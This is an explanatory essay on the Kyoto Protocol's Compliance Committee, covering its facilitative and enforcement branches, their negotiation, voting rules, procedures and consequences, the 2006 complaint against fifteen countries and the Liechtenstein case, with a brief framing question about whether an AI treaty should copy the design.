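# The facilitative and enforcement branches of the Kyoto Protocol's Compliance Committee, and whether an AI treaty should copy them

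## Why the Kyoto Protocol's Compliance Committee had two branches

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty, limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Its Compliance Committee, which began work in 2006, had twenty elected members and dealt with countries' failures to meet their obligations. Ten members formed a facilitative branch, which gave advice and arranged assistance. The other ten formed an enforcement branch, which decided whether an industrialised country had failed to comply and applied set consequences. Brunnée (2003), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, described the Committee as the first compliance system under an environmental treaty to combine the two functions. Like Kyoto's negotiators, drafters of an international agreement on artificial intelligence would have to choose between one body that both helps and penalises countries and two that divide the work.

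### Emission limits and the market in units

Governments adopted the Protocol on 11 December 1997 under the 1992 UN climate convention, and it came into force in 2005. It set emission limits only for the countries listed in Annex I of the convention (Annex I Parties), which are the industrialised countries and the former communist countries of Europe. Together they committed to cutting their emissions to at least 5 percent below the 1990 level over a first commitment period, 2008 to 2012. National targets ranged from a cut of 8 percent to an increase of 10 percent. A second commitment period ran from 2013 to 2020.

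Each country's target translated into a quantity of emissions called the assigned amount. For the first period, which lasted five years, this was the country's target percentage of its 1990 emissions, multiplied by five. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and promised an 8 percent cut could emit 92 × 5 = 460 million tonnes over the period. It held this allowance as one-tonne units in an electronic account called its national registry, and at the end it needed a unit for every tonne it had emitted.

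A government that expected to exceed its assigned amount could buy these units from one with some to spare, or earn credits by paying for emission cuts elsewhere. It could earn credits for projects in other Annex I countries through joint implementation, and for projects in developing countries through the clean development mechanism. The economic case was that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so countries where cuts are expensive should be able to pay for cheaper ones abroad.

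Trading also made inaccurate emissions accounts more harmful. Suppose the country in the example emits 470 million tonnes but reports 450 million. It has exceeded its limit by 10 million tonnes, yet its accounts show 10 million spare units. It sells them, and the buyer uses them to cover 10 million tonnes of extra emissions. Together the two countries are now 20 million tonnes over their limits, but both appear to be in compliance. Brunnée calls this danger "over-selling". To guard against it, the trading rules required each country to keep a reserve of units. If a seller's reserve fell too low, the units it had sold did not count for the buyer until the seller corrected the problem. Buyers therefore had a reason to care about a seller's accounts, and no one could price a unit sensibly without reliable emission figures.

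For this reason, a country's eligibility to use the trading and project schemes depended on its reporting. Each Annex I Party had to run a national system for estimating its emissions, submit an inventory every year and maintain its registry. Expert review teams then checked the work. *EC Compliance with the International Climate Regime*, a study of European climate law, divides the inventory review into an initial check for completeness and format, a comparison across countries and years, and an individual examination of data and methods. A team that found a serious problem could raise a question of implementation, the formal allegation that opened a case. Another body had to decide whether the country was in noncompliance, which kept the technical reviewers out of a politically sensitive judgement.

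### Two theories of why states fail to comply

Scholars in the 1990s disagreed about what such a body should do. *The New Sovereignty* (1995), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, set out what became known as the managerial view. The Chayeses assumed that states generally sign treaties intending to keep them. When a state falls short, they argued, the usual causes are unclear rules, economic or social changes outside its control, or a lack of staff, institutions or money. A penalty does little to help an environment ministry that has no one to compile its emissions inventory. They recommended clearer rules, open reporting, technical and financial help, and a continuing discussion in which governments have to justify their conduct to one another. They expected this to work because states depend on membership in many international bodies and need to remain in good standing.

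The Chayeses' case against sanctions was partly practical. Treaties seldom authorise sanctions, states seldom use them, and in practice only major powers can impose them, mostly on weak countries. A government that retaliates against a violator may also need that country's support later. The Chayeses also addressed deliberate noncompliance. They argued that if open reporting makes discovery likely, a government considering a violation can expect to gain less from it, whether or not a sanction follows.

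The evidence for the managerial view was that most states comply with most treaties, with hardly any enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted this evidence but denied that it showed enforcement was unnecessary. They gave the example of a school official who attends orchestra concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its music budget. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so the official decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra with less rehearsal time may have chosen easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that they promised what they would have done anyway.

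This is a strong objection, and it is hard to answer from compliance records because no one can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues proposed to judge treaties by their "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from that baseline. In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to lower them. If one cheats, the other suspends cooperation for a number of rounds. A two-round suspension is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs and discount rate the model assumes, but the general result is that deeper agreements need larger penalties. A penalty here can be any measure that leaves a state no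 better off for violating the agreement.

Kyoto seemed to require deep emissions cuts from at least some countries. Brunnée cites an estimate that the United States would have had to emit 30 to 35 percent less than its projected level for 2008–2012, and describes Canada's position as similar.

The best reply to the enforcement view is that it identifies a need without showing that treaties can meet it. The selection problem makes the good compliance record uninformative, but it does not establish that the penalties states are willing to write into a treaty would sustain a deep one. Brunnée makes a related criticism that the theory does not explain how a group of states comes to agree on sanctions and impose them. Kyoto's main penalty required a country to make up its excess emissions in the next period, plus 30 percent. The IPCC's *Climate Change 2007*, the assessment by the UN's climate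 science panel, reports the economist Scott Barrett's argument that such a country could miss the next target too and carry the debt forward indefinitely, bargain for a looser target, or withdraw.

The two views are more compatible than their labels suggest. Downs and colleagues wanted penalties only where the incentive to violate is strong, and the Chayeses' remedies suit cases where it is weak. One treaty can involve both kinds of case, but they are hard to tell apart because a government that has decided not to comply has an incentive to claim that it can't.

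### The negotiations, 1998–2005

Article 18 of the Protocol left the procedures for handling noncompliance to the meeting of the Parties, the assembly of all Kyoto countries, which was to approve them at its first session. In November 1998, governments meeting in Buenos Aires set up a working group to draft the procedures by November 2000.

The obvious precedent was the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, which had a single committee. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (1999), a reporting service that follows UN environmental talks, covered an October 1999 workshop in Vienna where Madhava Sarma, the Montreal Protocol's executive secretary, described its procedure. He said the procedure was based on the assumption that every country wanted to comply and needed help with whatever prevented it. For Kyoto, he suggested a facilitative procedure for all cases and a legal one for noncompliance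 found to be "willful".

Susan Biniaz presented a different division on behalf of the United States. Government representatives would handle facilitation in one body, and independent experts would handle enforcement in another. The obligation at stake would determine whether a case went to enforcement. A country that missed its emissions target would face binding consequences known in advance, whatever its reasons. The World Wildlife Fund and the Center for International Environmental Law, an advocacy group, also proposed two bodies. In their proposal, a screening committee would direct cases to one body or the other, and each body could pass a case to the other.

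One participant objected that the Montreal Protocol had handled missed targets through facilitation, and others asked why enforcement should apply only to developed countries. Biniaz answered that developing countries' obligations were too imprecise to enforce. Another participant wanted the whole system built around facilitation, because countries under pressure might leave the treaty.

Sarma's suggestion and Biniaz's American proposal both had two tracks, but they would have produced quite different institutions. Sarma's would have required someone to decide why a country had failed to comply before choosing the procedure. Article 18 left room for this, since it required the Parties to take into account the "cause, type, degree and frequency" of noncompliance. Biniaz's would have avoided that inquiry and given governments and traders more certainty, but it would have sent countries unable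 to comply to the same body as countries unwilling to. The final rules assigned cases according to the obligation at issue, which is much closer to Biniaz's proposal.

Support for two branches grew during 2000. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the Workshop on Compliance*, the European Union asked at a workshop in Bonn in March for a standing body with separate facilitative and enforcement branches, and for enforcement members with judicial experience. The parties found it harder to agree on scope. *Highlights from FCCC SB-12 Informal Meetings, Wednesday, 7 June 2000* (2000) reports that Canada, the United States, the European Union and Switzerland supported a system that applied to all commitments. Saudi Arabia and China wanted the text to specify that the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries carry heavier duties, applied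 between Annex I countries and the rest. Australia and Canada opposed this.

By October the two branches were settled. *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (UN Framework Convention on Climate Change [UNFCCC], 2000), a draft by the working group's chairmen, includes them without the square brackets that mark disputed wording. Much of the rest is in brackets. The draft left open whether the enforcement branch would have equal numbers of members from Annex I and other countries, a larger share from Annex I, or seats allocated by region. It also left open whether appeals would go to the meeting of the Parties, go to a court-like panel of three, or not be allowed.

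Membership and the consequences of noncompliance were the most contentious of these questions. The Umbrella Group, which by the end of the talks meant Japan, Canada, Russia and Australia, argued that Annex I countries should hold a majority on the enforcement branch because only they would face enforcement. The G-77 and China, the negotiating bloc of developing countries, wanted seats allocated by region. When governments met in The Hague in November 2000, Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reported a suggestion to give Annex I countries seven of the ten seats on the facilitative branch as well. The Hague conference ended without agreement, and the United States rejected the Protocol in March 2001.

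The remaining governments reached a political deal in Bonn in July 2001. Developing countries won regional seats on both branches, and in exchange the enforcement branch could not make decisions without a majority of its Annex I members. UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms on compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), a draft from the last day of the Bonn meeting, already contains the seats and voting rules of the final version.

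Governments turned the deal into legal text at Marrakesh that autumn. The Umbrella Group had considerable leverage there because, with the United States gone, the Protocol could not come into force without most of the other large emitters. The group's members presented one demand after another as a condition of ratifying. *Report to CAN on Compliance Section of Marrakech Accords* (Wiser, 2001) describes the bargaining from the perspective of the environmental groups, which wanted strong rules.

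| Who | What they wanted | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and Russia | No right for one country to bring a case against another | Nothing; the right stayed |
| Japan | No compulsory action plan for countries with reporting failures, or a weaker one | "Regular" progress reports in place of quarterly ones |
| Russia | Confidentiality for information a country submits in its own case | Confidentiality until the final decision, if the branch agrees |
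| Russia and other former communist countries | Financial help through the facilitative branch | Help from sources outside the funds for developing countries |
| Umbrella Group | Six months after the final review to buy missing units | 100 days, up from one month |
| G-77 and China | Oversight of the enforcement branch by the meeting of the Parties | Appeals on emissions targets only, and only over unfair procedure |
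| European Union | Enforcement decisions that stand during an appeal | The rule it asked for |

Wiser also noted that the negotiators had concentrated throughout on the enforcement branch and had written no specific procedures for the facilitative branch. The meeting of the Parties adopted the Marrakesh rules as decision 27/CMP.1 at its first session, in Montreal in December 2005.

### Members and votes

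The committee had a plenary, a bureau and the two branches. All twenty members sat in the plenary, which reported to the meeting of the Parties, drafted rules of procedure and dealt with the budget. The bureau allocated each case to a branch. It consisted of the chair and vice-chair of each branch, two from Annex I countries and two from other countries.

UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), the text sent to the Montreal session for adoption, gave each branch ten members, each with an alternate. The five UN regional groups had one seat each, the small island developing states had one, and Annex I and non-Annex I countries had two each. Members served as individuals, not as government representatives, though Wiser remarked that most governments expected them to favour their own countries. Members of the enforcement branch needed legal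 experience, while the facilitative branch was meant to have a balance of scientific, technical, economic and legal backgrounds.

Both branches had to seek consensus first, and if that failed they could decide by three-fourths of the members present and voting. The enforcement branch also needed a majority of its Annex I members and a majority of its other members. If the Eastern European and Western seats go to Annex I countries and the other regional and island seats do not, the branch has four Annex I members and six others. With all ten voting, three-fourths means eight votes, which the six others could reach with only two Annex I members. The additional rule raises that number to three, so any two Annex I members could block a finding against an Annex I country. The majority requirement for other members adds nothing in a full vote, because any eight votes already include at least four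 of the six, so it matters only when members are absent or abstain.

Under earlier treaties, a compliance committee usually made recommendations and the assembly of member countries decided. Kyoto also departed from this practice by letting its committee make decisions without the assembly's approval. Brunnée gives two reasons for the change. An assembly would have been too slow, and most of its members had no emission limits, so Annex I countries would have been judged by states that did not face the same risk. Governments kept control by fixing the consequences beforehand, so the enforcement branch decided only whether a country had failed to comply.

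### Article 18 and legal force

When the committee opened, Klaus Toepfer, the head of the UN Environment Programme, said the Protocol now had "teeth, as befits a legally binding treaty", according to UN News' *Compliance body set up for Kyoto Protocol on reducing greenhouse gases*. The emission limits were legally binding, but the last sentence of Article 18 required an amendment to the Protocol for any procedures "entailing binding consequences" for exceeding them. Governments had included this requirement in 1997 because they could not agree on what the consequences should be.

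Making the consequences of non-compliance binding required an amendment to the Protocol. The Parties could adopt one only after the Protocol came into force, and it would bind only the countries that ratified it, so a country worried about penalties could decline. To close this gap, an early plan would have let countries use the market mechanisms only if they accepted a supplementary agreement on compliance. Japan, Russia and Australia resisted binding consequences, and the plan was dropped. The Marrakesh text left the legal form of the compliance procedures for the Parties to decide at a future meeting, but it required every country that used the mechanisms to accept the enforcement branch's authority over its eligibility.

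Saudi Arabia proposed the missing amendment in 2005. The Montreal session adopted the compliance rules by ordinary decision, which is not normally legally binding, and agreed to consider the amendment separately, aiming to decide by 2007. According to the UNFCCC, the discussion continued until the Doha conference closed it in 2012, and no amendment followed.

Brunnée and Wiser both thought at the time that the legal form mattered less than the dispute suggested. Brunnée argued that a government determined to resist a penalty would resist even a binding one, and that a decision that applied to every country might work better than an amendment that countries could avoid by not ratifying. But Wiser regarded a ratified instrument as the strongest sign that governments meant to respect the results.

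Their argument is more convincing for some consequences than for others. Other countries and the secretariat can carry out a suspension from emissions trading without the suspended country's help, so its legal status makes little practical difference. A deduction from the next period's assigned amount is weaker, because it has no effect unless the country accepts a limit for that period, and neither a decision nor an amendment could force it to accept one.

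## How a case was sent to one branch or the other

Under Decision 27/CMP.1 (UNFCCC 2005), an expert review team could raise a question of implementation in its report on a country. A country could also raise one about its own performance, or about another country's if it supplied corroborating information. The Compliance Committee could not raise a question itself. Nor could environmental groups or international organisations, although they could send factual and technical information to the branch considering a case.

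In practice, nearly all cases came from the review teams, which had some discretion over which problems to raise. UNFCCC's *Experience of the facilitative branch of the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee* (2017), a review of that branch's first eleven years, reports that no country had raised a question about itself. The facilitative branch had received one complaint by countries about other countries, in 2006.

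Self-reporting fits the managerial view of compliance, which expects a state in difficulty to accept help, but the Kyoto rules made it risky. Under UNFCCC's *Rules of procedure of the Compliance Committee of the Kyoto Protocol* (2022), a country that raised a question about itself was to say which branch it wanted to act. But the bureau had to allocate every question according to the branches' mandates, whatever the country preferred. If a government had reported a breakdown in its own national system, its case would have gone to the enforcement branch and it could have lost its trading rights. Unsurprisingly, no government tried.

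### Which obligations went to which branch

The bureau only had to match each question to a branch's mandate. It had seven days to do this and could do it by email. The rules did not require it to hear from the country first or to find out why the country had failed to comply.

| Subject of the question | Branch |
|---|---|
| Emissions limit, before and during the commitment period | Facilitative, as early warning |
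| Emissions limit, once the final accounts were in | Enforcement |
| National system, annual inventory, and accounts of emission units | Enforcement; early warning from the facilitative branch until 2008 |
| Eligibility for the market mechanisms | Enforcement |
| Disputed corrections to an inventory or to unit accounts | Enforcement |
| Limiting the harm that climate policies do to developing countries | Facilitative |
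| Reporting on whether trading only supplemented emission cuts at home | Facilitative |
| Any other obligation, and every obligation of a developing country | Facilitative |

The enforcement branch handled the matters that a buyer of emission units had to rely on, which were the seller's emissions limit, accounts and right to trade. It also settled disputes between countries and their reviewers. A review team that found a faulty emissions estimate could calculate a replacement, called an adjustment. If the country rejected the adjustment, the branch had twelve weeks to decide whether to apply it. The country could end the dispute by accepting the adjustment any time before the decision.

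The facilitative branch had a general mandate to advise countries on carrying out the Protocol and promote compliance with all its commitments. In 2011 its members concluded that this mandate allowed them to approach a country even when nobody had raised a question of implementation. Decision 27/CMP.1 also gave the branch two specific subjects, the effects of climate policies on developing countries and the balance between trading and domestic cuts. By mid-2017 it had taken no action on either.

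Early warning was potentially the facilitative branch's most useful task, because the enforcement branch could act on an emissions limit only after a country had missed it. The facilitative branch could warn a country about its limit throughout the commitment period, but its mandate to give early warning about national systems, inventories and unit accounts ended when the first commitment period began in January 2008. The Committee had first met in March 2006, so the branch had less than two years for this work. The cut-off addressed the risk that countries would not build their systems in time, but not the risk that a system would deteriorate after passing review, for example when staff left or a contract changed hands. In 2013 the branch noted that reviewers had raised many issues about national systems and that its power to give early warning about them was limited.

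Cases were sorted by obligation, so two failures with the same cause could fall to different branches. For example, a small climate office with too few staff might be late with both its annual emissions inventory and its national communication, a longer report on climate policy that countries submitted every few years. The late inventory would be a matter for the enforcement branch, and the late national communication would be a matter for the facilitative branch. Up to mid-2017, the bureau had not allocated any question from a review team to the facilitative branch.

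### The procedure and its time limits

The branch that received a question first conducted a preliminary examination to check that the question was supported by enough information, was not trivial or ill-founded, and concerned a requirement of the Protocol. It skipped this examination when a country had raised the question about itself. If the branch decided to proceed, it sent the country a notice identifying the question and the information it was based on.

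In the enforcement branch, the country could then reply in writing and ask for a hearing, where it could present its own experts. Hearings were public unless the branch decided otherwise. The members deliberated without the country present and adopted either a preliminary finding of noncompliance or a decision to drop the case. After a preliminary finding, the country could reply in writing again. If it did not reply in time, the branch confirmed the finding at once. Otherwise, the branch considered the reply and issued a final decision with reasons. A country could appeal only against a decision on its emissions limit.

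The enforcement branch had two timetables, an ordinary one and an expedited one for questions about eligibility.

| Step | Ordinary | Expedited |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation by the bureau | 7 days | 7 days |
| Preliminary examination | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Country's written reply | 10 weeks from the notice | 4 weeks from the notice |
| Request for a hearing | 10 weeks from the notice | 2 weeks from the notice |
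| Hearing | 4 weeks from the request or reply, whichever is later | 2 weeks from the request or reply, whichever is later |
| Preliminary finding | 4 weeks from the reply or hearing, or 14 weeks from the notice if there is no reply, whichever is latest | 6 weeks from the notice or 2 weeks from a hearing, whichever is shorter |
| Country's second reply | 10 weeks from the finding | 4 weeks from the finding |
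| Final decision | 4 weeks from the second reply | 2 weeks from the second reply |

If every time limit was used in full, an ordinary case took about 36 weeks and an expedited one about 15. The branch could extend the ordinary limits when circumstances warranted it. Speed mattered more in eligibility cases because a suspension took effect only with the final decision. Until then, a country that already had trading rights could keep selling units that its accounts might not support.

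Most reporting failures followed the expedited timetable because they also put the country's eligibility in question under decision 2/CMP.1, quoted in UNFCCC's *Provisional agenda and annotations* (2015). For example, a country had to have submitted its most recent annual inventory to be eligible (UNFCCC, 2005). The ordinary timetable applied mainly to cases about emissions limits. The enforcement branch used it for Liechtenstein because that case concerned the country's emissions limit, not its eligibility (UNFCCC, *Preliminary finding on question of implementation with respect to Liechtenstein*, 2024).

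The facilitative branch had far less procedure to follow. The three-week preliminary examination applied to it too, but after that it had no deadlines, no hearing and no separate preliminary and final decisions. It could hold a dialogue with the country, which in practice meant exchanging letters.

### What each branch could do

The facilitative branch could give advice, help a country get financial or technical assistance, and make recommendations. It could not declare a country in noncompliance, and decision 27/CMP.1 gave it no fund to pay for assistance. Its members also interpreted their power to make recommendations narrowly, as applying only when someone had raised a question of implementation, so a country that received an early warning could get advice and help in finding assistance, but not a formal recommendation.

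The enforcement branch had a fixed set of consequences for each kind of failure. When a country broke the rules on its national system, inventory or unit accounts, the branch declared it in noncompliance and required a plan within three months. The plan had to analyse the causes of the failure, describe how the country would fix them and set a timetable of no more than twelve months. The branch aimed to assess the plan within four weeks, and the country then had to report regularly on its progress.

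When a country failed an eligibility condition, the enforcement branch suspended its right to use the market mechanisms. The country could ask for reinstatement through a review team or directly from the branch. If a review team reported that the problem was gone, the branch had to restore eligibility unless it believed the problem remained. Suspensions had no fixed length and could end as soon as the country had fixed its reporting and the branch was satisfied.

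Exceeding an emissions limit had heavier consequences. The branch first counted any units the country had bought during the 100 days allowed after the final review. If the country was still short, it lost 1.3 times the shortfall from its assigned amount for the next commitment period. A country still 10 million tonnes short would lose 13 million tonnes. Decision 27/CMP.1 required these consequences to restore compliance and to "provide for an incentive to comply". In the example, the first 10 million tonnes make up for the excess emissions and the other 3 million are the incentive.

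The strength of the incentive depended on what a government expected units to cost later. If a unit costs €20 now, covering a shortfall of 10 million tonnes costs €200 million. With the 30 percent surcharge, a government that misses the target loses 13 million tonnes in the next period. If it expects to pay €15 a unit then, replacing them costs €195 million, so it saves money by missing the target. Waiting is cheaper whenever the expected later price is below about 77 percent of today's price. Interest makes waiting more attractive, since the government keeps its money for longer. Over a five-year delay, the surcharge equals about 5.4 percent a year, which is closer to the interest on a loan than to a fine.

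The country also had to submit an action plan showing how it would meet its next limit, with a timetable of up to three years. It lost the right to sell units but could still buy them, which made sense because it was short of units. To regain the right to sell, it had to show that it would meet its next limit or had already met it.

All this depended on there being a next period. Decision 27/CMP.1 set a rate of 1.3 for deductions from the second period and left the rate for later periods to an amendment. In 2024 the enforcement branch applied the 1.3 rate to Liechtenstein's second-period excess, citing the compliance rules but no amendment. Governments had not agreed a third period, so there was no third-period assigned amount to reduce.

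### Whether the cause of a failure mattered

Suppose two Annex I countries fail to produce a usable greenhouse gas inventory, one because its statistics office has lost most of its staff and the other because its government is hiding emissions above its limit. Under the allocation rules, both cases go to the enforcement branch. If it finds against them, both countries face a declaration of non-compliance, a required plan to fix the problem, and suspension from the Protocol's market mechanisms.

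Several provisions mentioned causes or circumstances, but they applied after allocation and changed little. In reporting cases, the enforcement branch had to take into account the "cause, type, degree and frequency" of the noncompliance, a phrase from Article 18 of the Protocol. The same provision required it to declare the country in noncompliance and demand a plan in every case. The cause could therefore affect what the branch asked for in the plan, and perhaps how long the country had to write it, but not whether the branch made the declaration. The provisions on suspension and on the 1.3 deduction did not mention cause. The facilitative branch had a broader duty to consider a country's circumstances, but this could help only countries whose cases reached it.

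The Committee also had to respect any flexibility that the meeting of the Parties had granted to former communist countries. Both this flexibility and the rule that kept developing countries out of the enforcement branch depended on a country's status. Status was the closest the allocation rules came to a test of capacity, but it was a crude measure because Annex I included countries still in transition to a market economy and left out Singapore and South Korea.

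Liechtenstein's explanation for its failure to comply did not soften the consequences. In UNFCCC's *Final decision* (2025), the enforcement branch recorded that the government attributed the failure to gaps in knowledge during staff changes, problems with access to the registry and administrative oversight. The branch also noted that Liechtenstein held enough units to cover its emissions and had failed only to retire them, that is, to surrender them against its limit, but it still confirmed all the consequences, including the 1.3 deduction. It closed the case only after Liechtenstein had retired the units, according to UNFCCC's *Decision on resolution of the question of implementation with respect to Liechtenstein* (2025).

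There is a good argument for ignoring the cause when the consequence is a suspension, because a buyer needs protection from unreliable units whether the seller's accounts are wrong through dishonesty or a shortage of staff. The extra 30 percent is harder to justify regardless of cause, because it is meant to influence a government's choice, and a government that missed its limit through an administrative error did not choose to miss it. The drafters may still have been right to allow no exceptions, since an exemption for incapacity would have invited false claims that the branch would have had to judge within weeks.

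Only one rule could have moved a case to the other branch because of why the country had failed to comply. Section IX, paragraph 12, of the procedures in decision 27/CMP.1 allowed the enforcement branch, "where appropriate" and at any stage of a case, to refer the question to the facilitative branch. The enforcement branch had to adopt a decision identifying the question and the information it was based on. The facilitative branch could then take up the case without a new preliminary examination. The rule gave no criteria for referral, so the enforcement branch could refer the case of a country that lacked the staff or money to comply.

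Only the enforcement branch could refer a case to the other branch, although the environmental groups had proposed in 1999 that both be able to. If a country ignored the facilitative branch's advice, a review team or another government would have had to raise a new question before the enforcement branch could act. The bureau could ask members of one branch to contribute expertise to the other's work without voting, but this did not transfer the case.

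The rules also left open whether a referral ended the enforcement case or only paused it, and whether the country could keep trading after a referral. If it could, a referral made out of sympathy for a selling country would have put buyers at risk. By mid-2017 the enforcement branch had refused every request for a referral because it considered referral inappropriate while a problem with a mandatory requirement remained unresolved.

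## The 2006 complaint against fifteen countries and the facilitative branch's later work

The Compliance Committee's first case went to the facilitative branch. It concerned late national communications, the countries' periodic reports on climate policy. The fourth round was due on 1 January 2006. The secretariat had to tell the Committee when a country was more than six weeks late, so the members were already looking at information on overdue reports at their first meeting, in March 2006.

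On 26 May the Committee received a complaint from South Africa on behalf of the G-77 and China, which it then chaired. According to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2006), the secretariat sent the complaint to fifteen countries. Ten were members of the European Union at the time (Germany, France, Italy, Austria, Ireland, Luxembourg, Portugal, Poland, Latvia and Slovenia), and the other five were Canada, Russia, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Liechtenstein. The bureau allocated it to the facilitative branch on 31 May.

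The fifteen countries had missed a reporting deadline, but the complaint was titled "Compliance with Article 3.1 of the Kyoto Protocol". Article 3.1 sets the emissions limits, which covered 2008–2012, so no country could have exceeded its limit in 2006. South Africa relied on the branch's general mandate and on its power to give early warning about those limits. This had some logic, because several of the countries also owed a separate report showing their progress under the Protocol, and without it other governments had less to go on in judging whether those countries would stay within their limits.

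Liechtenstein or Ukraine might have been late because they had no one able to write a report, but Germany and France can hardly have had that problem. The branch did not get as far as asking why any country was late, and neither of the decisions it drafted mentioned a reason.

### The tied vote

The branch began its preliminary examination on 31 May and put off a decision until 20 June. By then two of its ten members had resigned, one of them the vice-chair, and their alternates had taken over. Three other members were absent on 20 June, and UNFCCC's *Report on the Meeting* (2006) records that the branch lacked the quorum to decide anything, including who should be the new vice-chair. It voted electronically the next day, the last day of the three weeks allowed.

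| Draft decision | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed with the complaint | 4 | 4 | 2 | Failed |
| Do not proceed | 5 | 5 | 0 | Failed |
| Do not proceed against Latvia | 7 | 1 | 2 | Adopted |
| Do not proceed against Slovenia | 7 | 1 | 2 | Adopted |

Latvia's reports had arrived on 25 May, the day before the complaint, and Slovenia's on 12 June. The branch must have left abstentions out of its count in those two decisions, because a decision needed three-fourths of the members "present and voting" and seven out of ten would have fallen short. On that basis, the decision to proceed needed six of the eight votes cast and got four, and the decision not to proceed needed eight of ten and got five.

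Under the draft decision to proceed, the branch would have offered each country advice and finished the case at its September meeting. The draft restated the complaint as a failure to submit national communications with the required supplementary information. It also changed the legal basis from early warning about emissions limits to early warning about reporting, which fitted the facts much better.

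The draft decision not to proceed relied on formal objections. South Africa had written for a group, but the rules accepted complaints only from a country acting on its own behalf. The complaint did not clearly name each accused country. It also lacked corroborating information and did not show which commitment was at stake.

The objection to a group complaint was a fair reading of the rules, but South Africa, as a party to the Protocol, could easily have fixed the problem by resubmitting the complaint in its own name. The draft expressly left that open. The objection about evidence is less persuasive. The secretariat had been updating the Committee on overdue reports since March, so the members knew which countries were late.

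The published record lists the members' seats but not how each member voted. Only four of the ten voters held Western, Eastern European or Annex I seats, so at least one of the five who voted to drop the case must have held a seat for developing countries or small islands. The vote therefore did not split exactly between the accusers and the accused.

The rules had no default for a branch that could adopt neither decision. The members reported the outcome to the plenary, the plenary passed the report to the meeting of the Parties, and the case against the other thirteen countries ended there. No one resubmitted it. In its 2007 annual report, the Committee named only Canada, Ireland, Italy and Luxembourg as having failed to submit the communication with its supplementary information. All four were among the original fifteen, which suggests that the other eleven had reported without any help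 from the branch. Luxembourg still had not submitted its communication in 2008.

### Requests for guidance and the letters to Monaco

After the tie, the Committee twice asked governments what it should do about late reports, according to UNFCCC's 2017 review of the branch's experience. In 2007 it asked the meeting of the Parties whether they wanted any specific action when the secretariat reported a delay. The governments expressed concern about the delays but did not answer. In 2009, at the facilitative branch's suggestion, the Committee asked more broadly what it could do as part of its facilitative work. The governments urged the late countries to report "as a matter of priority" but again gave no guidance.

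The fifth national communications were due on 1 January 2010. In July, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the meeting* (2010), the branch's members stressed how serious it was for an Annex I Party to be late and saw a need for "proactive action". They would still have welcomed clarification, but they decided to develop their own practice without waiting for it, starting with Monaco.

The chair wrote to Monaco on 28 July 2010 to ask whether the branch could offer advice or assistance. Monaco replied on 16 September that it would submit its report by early November. When nothing had come by mid-November, the chair wrote again, asked for a date and repeated the offer. The report arrived on 25 March 2011, nearly fifteen months after the deadline.

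Monaco was late with its next national communication too. The chair wrote on 22 April 2014 with the same offer. Monaco replied on 18 June, explained the delay and said it did not need support. The branch closed the matter that September. The branch had also agreed in March 2014 to write to Slovenia if it missed the secretariat's deadline, but Slovenia reported in time.

The letters appear to have achieved little. The first may have prompted Monaco to act sooner, but Monaco still missed the date it had proposed by more than four months, and the problem recurred in the next reporting round. Monaco never took up the offer of help. The letters had a more lasting effect on the branch, which in 2011 treated the 2010 letters as a precedent for approaching a country when nobody had raised a question of implementation.

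### Early warning about emissions limits

The branch's power to warn countries about their emissions limits did not expire in 2008, and in February 2012 the members agreed on how to use it. The arrangements were provisional, and the members meant to revise them as cases came up. They worked as follows:

- A member or alternate who saw signs in an expert review report that a country might exceed its limit could bring them to the branch. Only review reports could start the process.
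- The branch decided whether to take up the matter, using the test for a preliminary examination as a guide.
- If it did, the chair wrote to the country and asked whether it wanted a dialogue.
- After that, the branch could give advice or help the country find financial and technical assistance.

The members also wanted to look at all the relevant reports before acting on any of them, so that they would treat countries alike.

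Italy was one of the first countries the branch considered, at the same February meeting. European Union members had pooled their targets and divided the total among themselves, so the branch first had to decide whether it could look at one of them separately. It decided that it could, but then found that the information on Italy was insufficient for an early warning. It reached the same conclusion about Austria and Croatia in October 2012, and about all three countries in September 2013. In September 2014, with newer reports available, it noted that all three were on track to meet their commitments and closed the cases. The only country that received a letter under the 2012 arrangements was Canada, which was already withdrawing from the Protocol.

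The branch may well have been right not to warn Italy, Austria and Croatia. Warning a country that turns out to be on course weakens the branch's credibility to some extent, and it had little to begin with. But the timing made the procedure poorly suited to its purpose. The branch agreed on its arrangements in the last year of the first commitment period, and the period was over when it looked at the three countries for the second time. By then, a warning about the first period could have led a government to acquire more units, but not to cut its emissions in that period.

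This was partly because only a review report could start the process. The members could not act on a government's budget, a newspaper report or their own forecast, and had to wait for the next review to resolve a doubt. They noted in 2013 that they could ask for expert advice, perhaps from the reviewers who had identified a problem, but had not found it necessary.

### Reading the review reports, 2013–2025

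After 2012 the branch focused increasingly on the expert reviews. A review team's choice of words could determine whether a country faced a case, and members of the Committee worried that different teams described similar problems differently. They discussed this with the lead reviewers at a workshop in March 2013, and 25 members and alternates and 50 lead reviewers attended a second workshop in March 2015. The branch was concerned about qualified phrases such as "generally complete", which left it unsure how serious a problem was.

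In 2015 the members had the more promising idea that a country might need help if reviewers repeated the same recommendation year after year and it did nothing. They read some reports as case studies and found such recommendations, but the work progressed slowly. In 2016, still looking for ways to make facilitation "more visible and attractive" to governments, the branch asked the secretariat for a written account of the branch's experience. By the time that account appeared in August 2017, the branch had exchanged letters with two countries, Monaco and Canada. The 2006 complaint was still the only question of implementation it had received from review teams, governments or the enforcement branch. International organisations and campaign groups had sent it no information.

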